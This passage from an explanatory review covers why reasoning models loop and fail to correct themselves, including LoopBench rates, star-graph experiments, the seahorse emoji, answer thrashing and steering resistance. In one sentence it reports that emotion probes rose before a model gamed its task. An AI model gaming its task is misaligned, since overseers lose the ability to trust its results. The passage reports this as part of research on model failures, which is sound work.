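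After these tests, the analyst can look for the components involved, starting with neurons or features whose activity grows with the number of copies of the phrase. The analyst can remove them for a single pass, at the position where the phrase is due to start again, and compare the next-token probabilities with those after removing equally active controls. If the model now writes a different token, a fresh run of the model on the new text should show lower activity in the same components at the following tokens. Together, these results would show that the components affect the text and that the text affects them in turn, which the published experiments have not yet shown for verbatim repetition.

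## Explaining loops in long reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and it can start to loop long before any sentence repeats word for word. The model tries an idea, rejects it, tries something else and returns to the first idea in new words, so a program that counts repeated phrases will miss the loop.

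Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Circular Reasoning*. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B one statement from each of twelve people and asked which people were telling the truth and which were lying. The puzzle has exactly two solutions, and the model found both. It could have stopped there, but it wrote that such puzzles normally have only one solution, concluded that it must have made a mistake and looked for another approach. It kept returning to the same two solutions and eventually repeated the same few sentences without stopping.

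Each round of such a loop ends with a sentence like "I must have made a mistake", and almost any continuation of that sentence starts another round, so the early rounds can occur without copying.

### Cycles of meaning before cycles of words

Duan and colleagues looked for circles of this kind in answers that ended in repeated sentences. The answers came from Qwen3-8B and from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was made by distillation, or training a smaller model on text from a larger one. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence and grouped sentences with similar averages into 200 clusters, so each answer became a sequence of cluster numbers. In their examples, this sequence settled into a regular cycle before the sentences began to repeat word for word.

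But the clusters are fairly loose. One contains "Which is the same as before", "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful". These sentences are more alike in their doubtful tone than in their content, so the cycle may consist of attempts followed by doubts, which could also occur in an answer that later succeeds. An answer with more than 200 sentences must also reuse some clusters, so only the regular order in which they recur is evidence of a loop. A stricter test would form the clusters from the text before the verbatim repetition and compare the result with equally long answers that never looped.

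Duan and colleagues also compared the model's activations at the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, from one verbatim cycle to the next. After several cycles the activations were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. This confirms that the model returns to the same internal state, but it is little evidence of what causes the loop, because a fixed network that reads nearly the same text will compute nearly the same activations.

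### How often reasoning loops

Duan and colleagues measured loop rates with LoopBench, a set of 700 problems they generated with OpenAI's GPT-5, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of digits (square roots, long division and Newton's method), and four require long chains of dependent steps (the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes). They counted repeated sentences (statement loops) separately from repeated digits (numerical loops).

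At temperature 0.6, each of the twelve open reasoning models produced statement loops in at least 4% of its answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the highest rate, 44.86%. The rate was at most 2.05% in base models, which have had only pretraining, and at most 2.86% in models with ordinary instruction tuning. Numerical loops, however, were about as common in base models as in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate of statement loops fell from 61.43% at temperature 0.1 to 3.86% at temperature 1.0.

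These rates depend as much on the problems as on the models. One published path-planning problem has no solution. Every move changes the sum of the coordinates by one, the route must take this sum from 0 to 36, and the rules forbid every intermediate point where the sum is divisible by 3, so no route can get past 3. One of the square-root problems asks for 700 decimal places of √99980001, which is exactly 9999. A correct answer therefore contains 700 zeros and could count as a numerical loop, defined as a repeated stretch of more than 500 tokens. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems that all have answers, the 7-billion-parameter model had a statement loop on only two. Duan and colleagues also applied a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used, to all the open models, so rates may be higher without it.

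Circular reasoning also occurs outside mathematics. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) examined 4,007 failures by models that reasoned before writing long literary reviews, and found semantic loops in the reasoning of 3,551 (89%). About 96% of the loops arose under three of the assessment criteria, all of which called for some kind of enumeration. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that 11% of 2,847 failed reasoning traces returned to states the model had already explored. The 89% and 11% are shares of failures, and the second comes from a sample that gave short and long traces equal weight, so neither is a rate for ordinary use.

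Most of the available loop rates for models released in 2026 come from inputs designed to cause problems. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used attacks that provoke endless reasoning and questions that lack a necessary premise. On these inputs, GLM-4.7-Flash looped persistently in 36.8% of its answers and Qwen3.6-27B in 28.8%. They describe spontaneous loops as relatively rare and hard to collect. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) also reports loops in Google's Gemma 4 models, including "soft" loops, in which a model keeps extending a numbered list but the entries all become the same answer. There seem to be no published loop rates for the strongest models of late 2026 in ordinary use.

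### Early warning with a cumulative sum

If a model starts repeating ideas before it repeats exact words, a monitor might detect a loop early. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish sentences in a verbatim loop from normal ones by their average activations. It was at least 98% accurate on the models they tested, which is unsurprising because activations in a loop are so uniform. They then applied the classifier to sentences from before the repetition began.

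A single suspicious sentence means little, so the monitor keeps a running total known as a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r)

Here x(i) is the classifier's score for sentence i, and r is the average score in answers that don't loop. With r = 0.2, for instance, the scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 give totals of 0, 0.7, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.9. The total falls back after an isolated high score but keeps growing during a run of them. The monitor raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

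On eight reasoning models with greedy decoding, the monitor gave an alarm before the repetition in 64% to 76% of looping answers. On average, the alarm came 37 to 51 sentences (roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before the repetition began. The monitor also gave false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal answers. Without requiring several sentences in a row, it caught 72% to 86% of loops but gave false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal answers.

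How useful the alarms are depends on how common loops are. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the detection rate was 74% and the false alarm rate was 24%. At those rates, 72% of alarms are correct if 45% of answers loop, but only 14% are correct if 5% of answers loop.

The false alarm rate is also surprisingly high. Duan and colleagues sampled a separate set of 50 normal answers per model and set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total in that set. If the test answers had resembled those 50, only about 2% should have exceeded even the highest total. The monitor evidently needs to be recalibrated for each kind of problem.

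### Hard steps and easy detours

Activations can show that a model is entering a loop without explaining why. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trace looping to training. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram, a run of 30 words or tokens, at least 20 times. A looser criterion, ten appearances of a 10-gram, flagged far more answers, but on inspection nearly all the extra ones contained only harmless repetition, such as repeated use of a formula.

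With greedy decoding on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, so the gap must come from errors in what the student learned. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers on the hardest third and 13% on the easiest third.

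Pipis and colleagues explain how such errors could lead to loops with a small mathematical result. Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common in the training text. In each one, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p, and with probability p takes an easy action, such as restating the problem. The correct step differs between the situations, and the student can't tell the situations apart. It must therefore use the same probabilities everywhere: q(0) for the easy action and q(1) to q(n) for the hard steps. Training maximises the average log-probability of the teacher's actions:

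p·log q(0) + ((1 − p)/n)·Σ log q(i), with the sum running over the n hard steps

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so the rate of gain must be equal for all of them:

p/q(0) = ((1 − p)/n)/q(i)

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, this becomes 0.3/q(0) = 0.14/q(i). The probabilities are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.14, and since 0.3 + 5 × 0.14 = 1, the easy action gets 0.30 and each hard step gets 0.14. The teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time, but a student under greedy decoding always takes the easy action. If that action leads back to the same situation, the student never gets out. With p = 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough for this to happen.

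Sampling lets the student escape the loop. The table shows the average number of times the student takes the easy action before it tries a hard step, calculated by applying the softmax formula to these probabilities.

| Temperature | Probability of the easy action | Average number of detours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | endless |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

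Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a toy task using star graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a root, and several separate paths lead from the root to different end points, one of which is the goal. They trained the model on walks that moved one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Every move is easy to learn except the choice at the root, where the model must work out which path leads to the goal.

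With five paths of four steps each, a transformer with 85 million parameters never learned this choice properly. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. At temperature 0.2, it returned from the root to the start 6.16 times on average, compared with 9.0 in the table. With paths of only two steps, the model learned the choice at the root, and the loops almost disappeared.

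Raising the temperature shortened the loops but didn't correct the learned probabilities. When the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model reached the goal 72.25% of the time at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Evidence from compressed models also fits this account. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) stored the weights of two Qwen3 models with only two bits each, which makes their computation less accurate but doesn't change what they were trained on. Loops became more common both before and after the models reached an answer. An unsolved step doesn't explain the loops after an answer, because the model already has something to submit. The model in the truth-teller puzzle had already reached an answer when it looped. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models also often found the answer and then got stuck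 announcing how they would present it. Unlike the other models Pipis and colleagues tested, they looped more on easy problems.

### Errors that recur at the same decision

A model can also loop when no step is hard. In another version of the star-graph task, each training walk followed one of the five paths, picked at random, to its end and went back to the start if the path was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, for example 25% for one path and 15% for another. Such errors hardly matter under sampling, but they determine which path greedy decoding picks.

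The errors were correlated over time. If they had changed from one visit to the next, they would have done little harm, because the model would have tried different paths. On consecutive visits to the root, the model's top choice was the same 80.46% of the time. It visited its favourite path 11.84 times on average and reached the goal only 44.43% of the time. At the higher temperatures tested, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

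The model's preferences must come partly from something that doesn't change during the walk, most likely the description of the graph in the prompt. Self-reinforcement, where each visit to a path makes the next visit more likely, can't explain why the second-ranked choice also stayed the same 60.29% of the time, because greedy decoding never selects that choice. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favour paths not yet visited, the loops disappeared under greedy decoding.

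In these loops, each wrong turn produces text that leads the model back to the same decision, but that text doesn't necessarily make the wrong turn more likely. The probability of another round can stay constant, as it roughly did in the star graph with resets and exploration. When Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand an endless loop, the model became more certain of going back to the start each time it did so. In the version without exploration, the average number of returns at temperature 0.2 rose from 6.16 to 33.52. A very small amount of repetitive training text may therefore be enough to make loops reinforce themselves.

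Writing about a failed attempt can also make a model more likely to repeat it. In a graph with ten paths, the teacher took the correct path half of the time and each of four wrong paths 12.5% of the time. A student that can't tell the paths apart gives each 10%. Once the walk has tried a wrong path and returned, the student can recognise that path as one of the four and give it 12.5%. The other nine share the remaining 87.5%, or about 9.7% each, so the failed path becomes the student's most likely choice. Under greedy decoding, the trained model took its most frequent path 16.89 times on average. Pipis and colleagues offer the calculation only as a possible explanation for this repetition, but if it is correct, the repetition comes from a feedback loop through the generated text.

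### Handing the text to the teacher

Real reasoning doesn't divide into a few distinct actions, so Pipis and colleagues examined some of the student's loops by letting the teacher take over. One AIME problem puts twelve letters into random pairs, sorts each pair alphabetically and asks how likely the last pair in the sorted list is to contain G. Under greedy decoding, the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, kept restating how the pairs are sorted. When each model continued the text five times from just before the final loop, the student looped every time and the teacher never did. In 50 continuations at temperature 0.7, the teacher reached at least one key insight 34 times and the student once, as judged by GPT-5.

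The second problem was to count the eight-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The student made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it corrected the error in all five greedy continuations. The student eventually got out of this loop too, but then began listing the same sums over and over. When the teacher took over at that later point, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck as well.

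That last result is the most interesting one for studying loops through text, because the student's text made the teacher loop, which it rarely does on its own. The teacher received only that text, so the text must have been enough. This is only one case, though, and at temperature 0.7 the teacher still made progress in 34 of 50 continuations, compared with 10 for the student. The result also doesn't show that the same features were responsible in both models.

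### Attention as cause or symptom

Duan and colleagues agree that an impasse usually comes first, but they attribute the loop itself to attention. Shortly before sentences began to repeat, words of doubt such as "Wait" and "But" became more common and received a larger share of the model's attention. Once the repetition had started, attention shifted increasingly to the repeated text. They conclude that attention to these words of doubt starts the loop and attention to recent text sustains it.

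The evidence for the first half of this claim is a correlation, found by comparing 50 looping answers with 50 others. If "Wait" and "But" rise from 2% of the tokens to 6%, their share of attention will triple even if the model spreads its attention evenly. A model that can't solve a step will make more attempts and write "Wait" more often, so the extra attention may only be an effect of getting stuck.

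Zhang and colleagues went further and changed the attention. Their program estimates from the attention pattern whether a model is reasoning normally, reflecting too much or looping. In the last two cases, it rescales the attention in selected layers towards values from normal answers and lowers the weight on words in the model's own output that receive disproportionate attention. The average loop rate of five models fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. In the two newest, the rate fell from 36.8% to 26.4% (GLM-4.7-Flash) and from 28.8% to 26.4% (Qwen3.6-27B). So attention plays some causal role, but about three quarters of the loops remained. An arbitrary change of the same size might also disturb some loops, so the reduction is only moderate evidence that the particular pattern they corrected contributes to looping.

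There is better evidence that reading the repeated text sustains a loop once it has begun. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the repeated passages from the cached activations of models stuck in loops on long documents, and the share of looping outputs fell by more than 90 percentage points. (Their benchmark is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to the 700 reasoning problems.) The models were repeating text verbatim under greedy decoding, so the result offers little evidence about why a chain of thought starts to circle.

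Top-p sampling also makes loops hard to leave, independently of attention, because it can discard every alternative to the repeated text. With a threshold of 0.9, escape becomes impossible once the probability of continuing the repetition reaches 0.9, or 0.82 if a temperature of 0.7 is applied first. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times. Between 71% and 100% of them, depending on the model, became impossible to leave under top-p sampling, compared with none under ordinary sampling. Duan and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.9 for their main results, so some of the loops they describe as nearly inescapable may have been locked by the sampling method.

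The two explanations are reasonably compatible if they apply to different stages. When the model reaches a step it has learned badly, it returns to earlier ideas, and its repeated attempts fill the text. Attention to that text then makes further attempts resemble the earlier ones until the wording repeats. To test this, one could take the text from just before a loop and lower the model's attention to the earlier attempts without changing the words. If the model still fails at the same step but no longer repeats itself, attention affects the repetition but not the failure.

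### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less, but Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between size and looping. Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are separated by model family and kind of loop. The table gives the LoopBench rates at temperature 0.6 and the rates that Pipis and colleagues measured on AIME problems with greedy decoding.

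| Model | Statement loops, LoopBench | Numerical loops, LoopBench | Loops, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | not tested | not tested | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | not tested |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | not tested |

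Within both families, statement loops become rarer as models get larger, as Pipis and colleagues would expect. In Qwen3, numerical loops become more common with size, which roughly offsets the drop in statement loops. The difference between the families is much larger than the effect of size. Qwen3 8B has fewer statement loops than the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. Training therefore seems to matter more than size, at least in this range.

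Larger models also mostly loop less in other studies. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that, in failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, larger models less often resumed from steps they had already shown to be wrong. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that smaller models collapsed sooner on long documents. In the Gemma 4 family, though, the kind of loop changes with size. Soft loops are most visible in the two small models and the 26-billion-parameter model, while tight verbatim loops are most visible in the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models.

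### What reinforcement learning changes

Bricken and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that reinforcement learning might adapt features to one another through the text. For example, a feature that makes the model write "Wait" could be useful because reading "Wait" activates other features involved in checking for mistakes. If such features exist, loops of doubt might be a side effect of a normally helpful interaction between them.

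The closest evidence concerns backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking step, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the overall average to get a steering direction.

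The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction did, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model thus already represented something relevant to backtracking, and later training taught the model to backtrack in response to it. The base model's direction did not directly promote "wait" or "but", so it probably represents something more abstract than those words.

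This looks like a feature that acts several tokens ahead, but it isn't yet an example of what Bricken and colleagues had in mind. The model learned from texts that another model had written, not by reinforcement learning on its own texts. As in other experiments with continuous steering, the effect may also not have passed through the text. The direction isn't specific to backtracking, since it was active in many other places, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Even random noise in the activations made the model write "Wait" more often.

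A more direct approach is to compare loop rates before and after reinforcement learning, but the only clean comparison shows almost no change. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by adding a small amount of reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning. Pipis and colleagues found loops in 45% and 43% of their answers respectively, and Duan and colleagues found statement loops in 12.0% and 13.4%. Heavier reinforcement learning might have a larger effect. But Pipis and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does not necessarily prevent loops, because it resembles training a model on the best of several of its own attempts, and the model can fail to learn from those just as a student can fail to learn from a teacher.

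No published experiment has shown that reinforcement learning adapts features to act through the text. A good test would compare versions of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning. For each version, the experimenter would activate a feature for a single token, let the model write the next sentence, and have a fresh copy of the same version read the text. If reinforcement learning had adapted the features to one another, the sentence would activate the features that check for mistakes more strongly in the later version than in the earlier one, and preventing this activation would reduce the later version's accuracy more.

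### Diagnosing a circular chain of thought

An analyst should first check whether the problem has a solution and whether the model had already found an acceptable answer before it began to loop. The analyst should then divide the reasoning into rounds. Because the wording changes between rounds, a person or a second model usually has to note what each passage tries and concludes. Three passages are a reasonable sign of a loop if they make the same attempt and reach the same conclusion, but not if they only use the same formula.

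As with verbatim copies, the analyst can then vary the number of completed rounds left in the text and count how many continuations begin another round of the same kind. If the share is 60% regardless of how many rounds are left, the problem itself leads the model to the same mistake each time, and deleting the earlier rounds won't help. If the share rises from 20% with no earlier rounds to 80% with five, the text of those rounds is contributing to the loop.

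Researchers can test the effect of wording by paraphrasing the earlier rounds. If the share falls back to 20%, the model was copying the wording. If it stays near 80%, the meaning of the earlier attempts matters, or perhaps only the fact that so many have failed. Replacing them with an equal number of different failed attempts can distinguish between these two explanations. It is worth looking for the features involved only after these tests, starting with those that become more active from round to round even when the wording changes.

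## Explaining failed self-correction

A model can write an answer, reject it in the next sentence and then write it again. The model rejected correct solutions in the truth-teller puzzle. In the cases below, the model is right to reject its answer, but its next attempt fails too.

For a model to keep failing to correct an error, something must make the error likely on every attempt, and something must make the model try again. The model's own text usually explains the retries, because a sentence like "No, that's wrong" prompts another answer. The error may come from outside that text, in which case the earlier attempts do little to cause the next failure.

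### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, has never included a seahorse emoji, and a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. In 2025, several language models wrongly answered that one existed, and some then wrote a series of wrong emojis, each followed by a correction. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes such an answer from ChatGPT and notes that Google's Gemini and Meta AI gave calm answers. The AI researcher Theia Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models learned the belief from the many people who hold it, or inferred it from the many other sea animals in Unicode.

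In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Vogel applied the logit lens to the activations in the model's intermediate layers before it writes the emoji. The lens showed a state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". When an emoji exists, this kind of state leads to the correct one, as when "horse" plus "emoji" produces the horse emoji.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang of what goes wrong next. The output layer compares the final activations with a list of numbers for each token and gives the best match the highest score. A state for "seahorse" plus "emoji" has no exact match, so the nearest token wins. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the final state contains one unit of "sea", one of "horse" and two of "emoji", and that a token scores the sum of the units it matches. The softmax formula then gives these probabilities:

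| Token | Score | If a seahorse emoji existed | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji | 4 | 53% | – |
| Horse emoji | 3 | 20% | 42% |
| Fish emoji | 3 | 20% | 42% |
| The word "seahorse" | 2 | 7% | 16% |

The model can react to the mismatch only once the wrong emoji is part of the text. In the next forward passes, it processes a horse emoji after text that introduced a seahorse, and it writes a correction. It then introduces the seahorse emoji again, which presumably recreates the original state.

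The evidence for these steps varies:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model claims that the emoji exists | Observed in its answers |
| A state for "seahorse" plus "emoji" forms | Measured with the logit lens |
| No token matches that state | Follows from the absence of the emoji in Unicode |
| The nearest token comes out | The wrong emoji is observed, and the explanation follows from how the output layer works |
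| Reading the wrong emoji triggers the correction | Inferred from the text |
| The original state forms again | Inferred from the text |

The logit lens gives limited evidence even for the measured step. According to *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the lens, it reveals only part of what goes on in a model. The lens also changes nothing in the model, so it can't show that the state causes the wrong emoji. To check the last two steps, an analyst could replace the wrong emoji with a neutral symbol and see whether the correction disappears, then apply the lens again before each later attempt.

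If the explanation is right, the wrong emojis keep the model trying but don't cause the next error. The error comes from the request for a seahorse, the belief that the emoji exists, and the lack of a seahorse emoji in the vocabulary, none of which changes between attempts. Some of the star-graph loops worked the same way. Since no further attempt can succeed, the model can only end the loop by ceasing to look for the emoji, ideally because it concludes that the emoji doesn't exist.

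### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar failure in which a correct answer was available. During training, the model's reasoning sometimes went back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In the published transcript, the model is asked for the area of a triangle. It derives S = 24 from −S/2 = −12, but then gives 48. It comments, "I keep writing 48 by accident", then writes 48 again. Later it blames a demon, decides to accept 48, changes its mind, derives 24 once more and gives 48 as its final answer.

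Anthropic often found this behaviour on problems where the label used to assign rewards was wrong. In the triangle problem, training had rewarded the model for the wrong answer, 48, regardless of its reasoning. If the model calculates 24 and then writes 48, training makes that whole sequence more likely, including the unexplained change from 24 to 48.

The internal evidence fits this account. An attribution graph for the answer "48" led back to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to a token from the problem statement. One of its outputs described a classic geometry problem with the standard answer 48.

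The "say 48" feature is active on the problem statement, which comes before anything the model writes. The push towards 48 was therefore present from the start, and every later attempt can receive it through the cached activations. Deleting the failed attempts would not remove it. Those attempts might still strengthen it by adding copies of "48" to the text, but they also add copies of "24". Anthropic reports no experiment that removed the feature or the earlier attempts, so the relative size of the two effects is unknown.

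Memorised answers explain only some cases. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, also describes thrashing on variable names in code, which need not involve a wrong reward label. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. A familiar sequence could push the model towards one next token even when the reasoning requires another.

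Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. That is around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct output, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect to see thrashing at an appreciable rate when people use either model.

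Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 nor its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a separate section on answer thrashing. Both have sections on behaviour during training, so the absence of a separate one on answer thrashing is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

### Emotion-related features and when they are active

Anthropic also looked for features related to emotion in Opus 4.6's thrashing transcripts and found three, all of which were active elsewhere too or in only some of the transcripts:

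| Feature | When it was active |
|---|---|
| Panic and anxiety | In cases of thrashing, and in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress |
| Self-deprecating admission of an error, usually a slip in speech or typing | In many thrashing transcripts |
| Frustration | In some thrashing transcripts, and when the model was stuck on a hard problem |

In one example of the last kind, the model tried to evaluate an integral and kept arriving at I = I. The frustration feature was active, but there was no thrashing.

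The panic feature would make a poor detector of thrashing. Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, roughly fifteen times the implied rate of thrashing. Even if it was active in every thrashing episode, more than nine in ten of the episodes it flagged would not involve thrashing.

Anthropic measured how such states change over time in Mythos Preview using probes, which are directions in the activations that stand for particular emotion concepts. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the card's welfare assessment, Anthropic derived the probes from the model's activations on synthetic stories. On average across 40 examples of thrashing, readings from the probes for negative emotions, especially "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged", rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned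 to normal when the model recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern.

These curves rise with the first error rather than before it, so they are no evidence that the emotional states caused it. The states could still prolong the thrashing, for example by making another outburst more likely than a calm check of the answer. Or they could just reflect the angry text, which the model processes on every pass. To find out, an analyst could rewrite the outbursts in neutral language and see whether the probe readings and the error rate fall. Suppressing the directions while keeping the text would show whether the directions affect the next attempt.

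The probes also rise when the cause of failure lies outside the model. In one episode, Mythos Preview had to use a broken command-line tool that returned no output. It kept changing its method, but all 847 attempts failed. The "frustrated" probe peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose towards the end as the model drafted and redrafted an apology. In some other cases the probes rose before the model gamed its task, and Anthropic says that representations of negative emotion may cause some undesirable behaviour.

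A feature's name describes the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes, so none of these results shows that the model feels anything. Anthropic is uncertain whether, or to what degree, concepts such as wellbeing apply to Claude, but considers it possible that they do. It calls thrashing one of the more concerning behaviours it found. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6, the model described thrashing as a plausible source of negative experience, though Anthropic regards such interviews as an imperfect way to learn about a model's perspective.

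### Recovery from off-topic steering

Models sometimes correct themselves while the source of the error is still present. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 38 requests for explanations and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic, keeping the steering on at every token. They set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. Another model split each answer into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

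In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was amplified. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering still affected the second attempt, which mentioned Snell's law, a law of optics.

Such recoveries were uncommon. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt scored higher than its first. For each of the four smaller models, that improvement occurred in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The method counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss an answer that drifted back to the subject without one.

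McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features involved in the recovery. They compared the model's activations on its own unsteered answers with those on the same answers randomly assigned to other requests, and picked 26 features that differed. Switching these off had a moderate effect:

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Answers that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
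| Steering, 26 features off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, similar random features off | – | 4.2% |

The drop from 3.8% to 2.8% is nearly three standard errors, assuming the almost 4,900 answers in each of the first two conditions are independent. On 20 new requests, switching features off reduced recoveries by 30% to 45%. The features therefore contribute to self-correction, but most recoveries still happen without them.

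What these features do is less clear. About half were more active on off-topic text, while the rest were either no more active on it or more active on relevant text. Removing either group reduced recovery by a similar amount, which doesn't fit the idea that the features simply detect irrelevant text. In answers where the model corrected itself, the features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers without a correction. After the restart, their activity fell to 2.1 times that level.

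McKenzie and colleagues also ran part of a replay test. They gave an unsteered copy of the model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered off-topic answers and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same requests. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, without any leftover effect of steering in the cached activations. The passages came from answers in which the steered model had later recovered, so they may be unusually likely to trigger a restart.

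When the unsteered copy restarted, it improved its answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. A rate of 50% is weak evidence that the correction helped, because an independent second attempt would beat the first about half the time, ignoring ties, and more often if restarts tend to follow especially bad attempts.

Another experiment provides better evidence that the text of a correction protects the rest of the answer. In 447 cases of recovery, McKenzie and colleagues scored only the text that followed, with steering on throughout:

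| Text before the scored passage | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

The middle row shows that relevant text alone helps the model stay on the subject. McKenzie and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement to this effect and leave the rest unexplained. The correction may be particularly useful context, or it may activate other mechanisms that resist the steering. Some of the difference may also come from selection, because they count only answers that improved as recoveries. Generating several new continuations from each correction, successful or not, would remove this selection effect.

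A model can write "Wait, that's not right" more often without getting better at correcting its answer. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%, but still only about half of them improved the answer. Training the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without raising their success rate.

The steering experiments and the triangle problem both involve a push towards the wrong output that continues after the correction. One possible reason the results differ is that an explanation extends over many tokens, so each relevant sentence can make the next one more likely to be relevant. The triangle answer depends on a single number, so the model can't recover gradually when it has to write that number. Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis.

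### Testing whether a correction helps

A useful measure of a correction is whether it lowers the chance of the same error on the next attempt. A long series of failures doesn't settle this. If the chance of error is 0.9 on every attempt and corrections have no effect, ten attempts in a row will still fail 35% of the time. The table compares this case with one in which each correction halves the odds of the error and one in which each raises them by half:

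| Effect of each correction | First 3 attempts all fail | First 5 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the error | 51% | 10% | practically 0% |
| None | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| Raises the odds by half | 80% | 76% | 73% |

Three failures hardly distinguish these three cases. Ten failures are strong evidence against the case where corrections work this well, but are consistent with either of the other two.

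Comparing early and late attempts across many answers can also mislead, because hard problems produce more attempts. Suppose that the chance of error is always 0.5 on half of the problems and 0.95 on the other half. The error rate is 73% on first attempts and 92% on fifth attempts, although no correction has had any effect. The analyst therefore needs to keep the problem fixed and change the text:

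1. Cut a transcript just before the model repeats the error.
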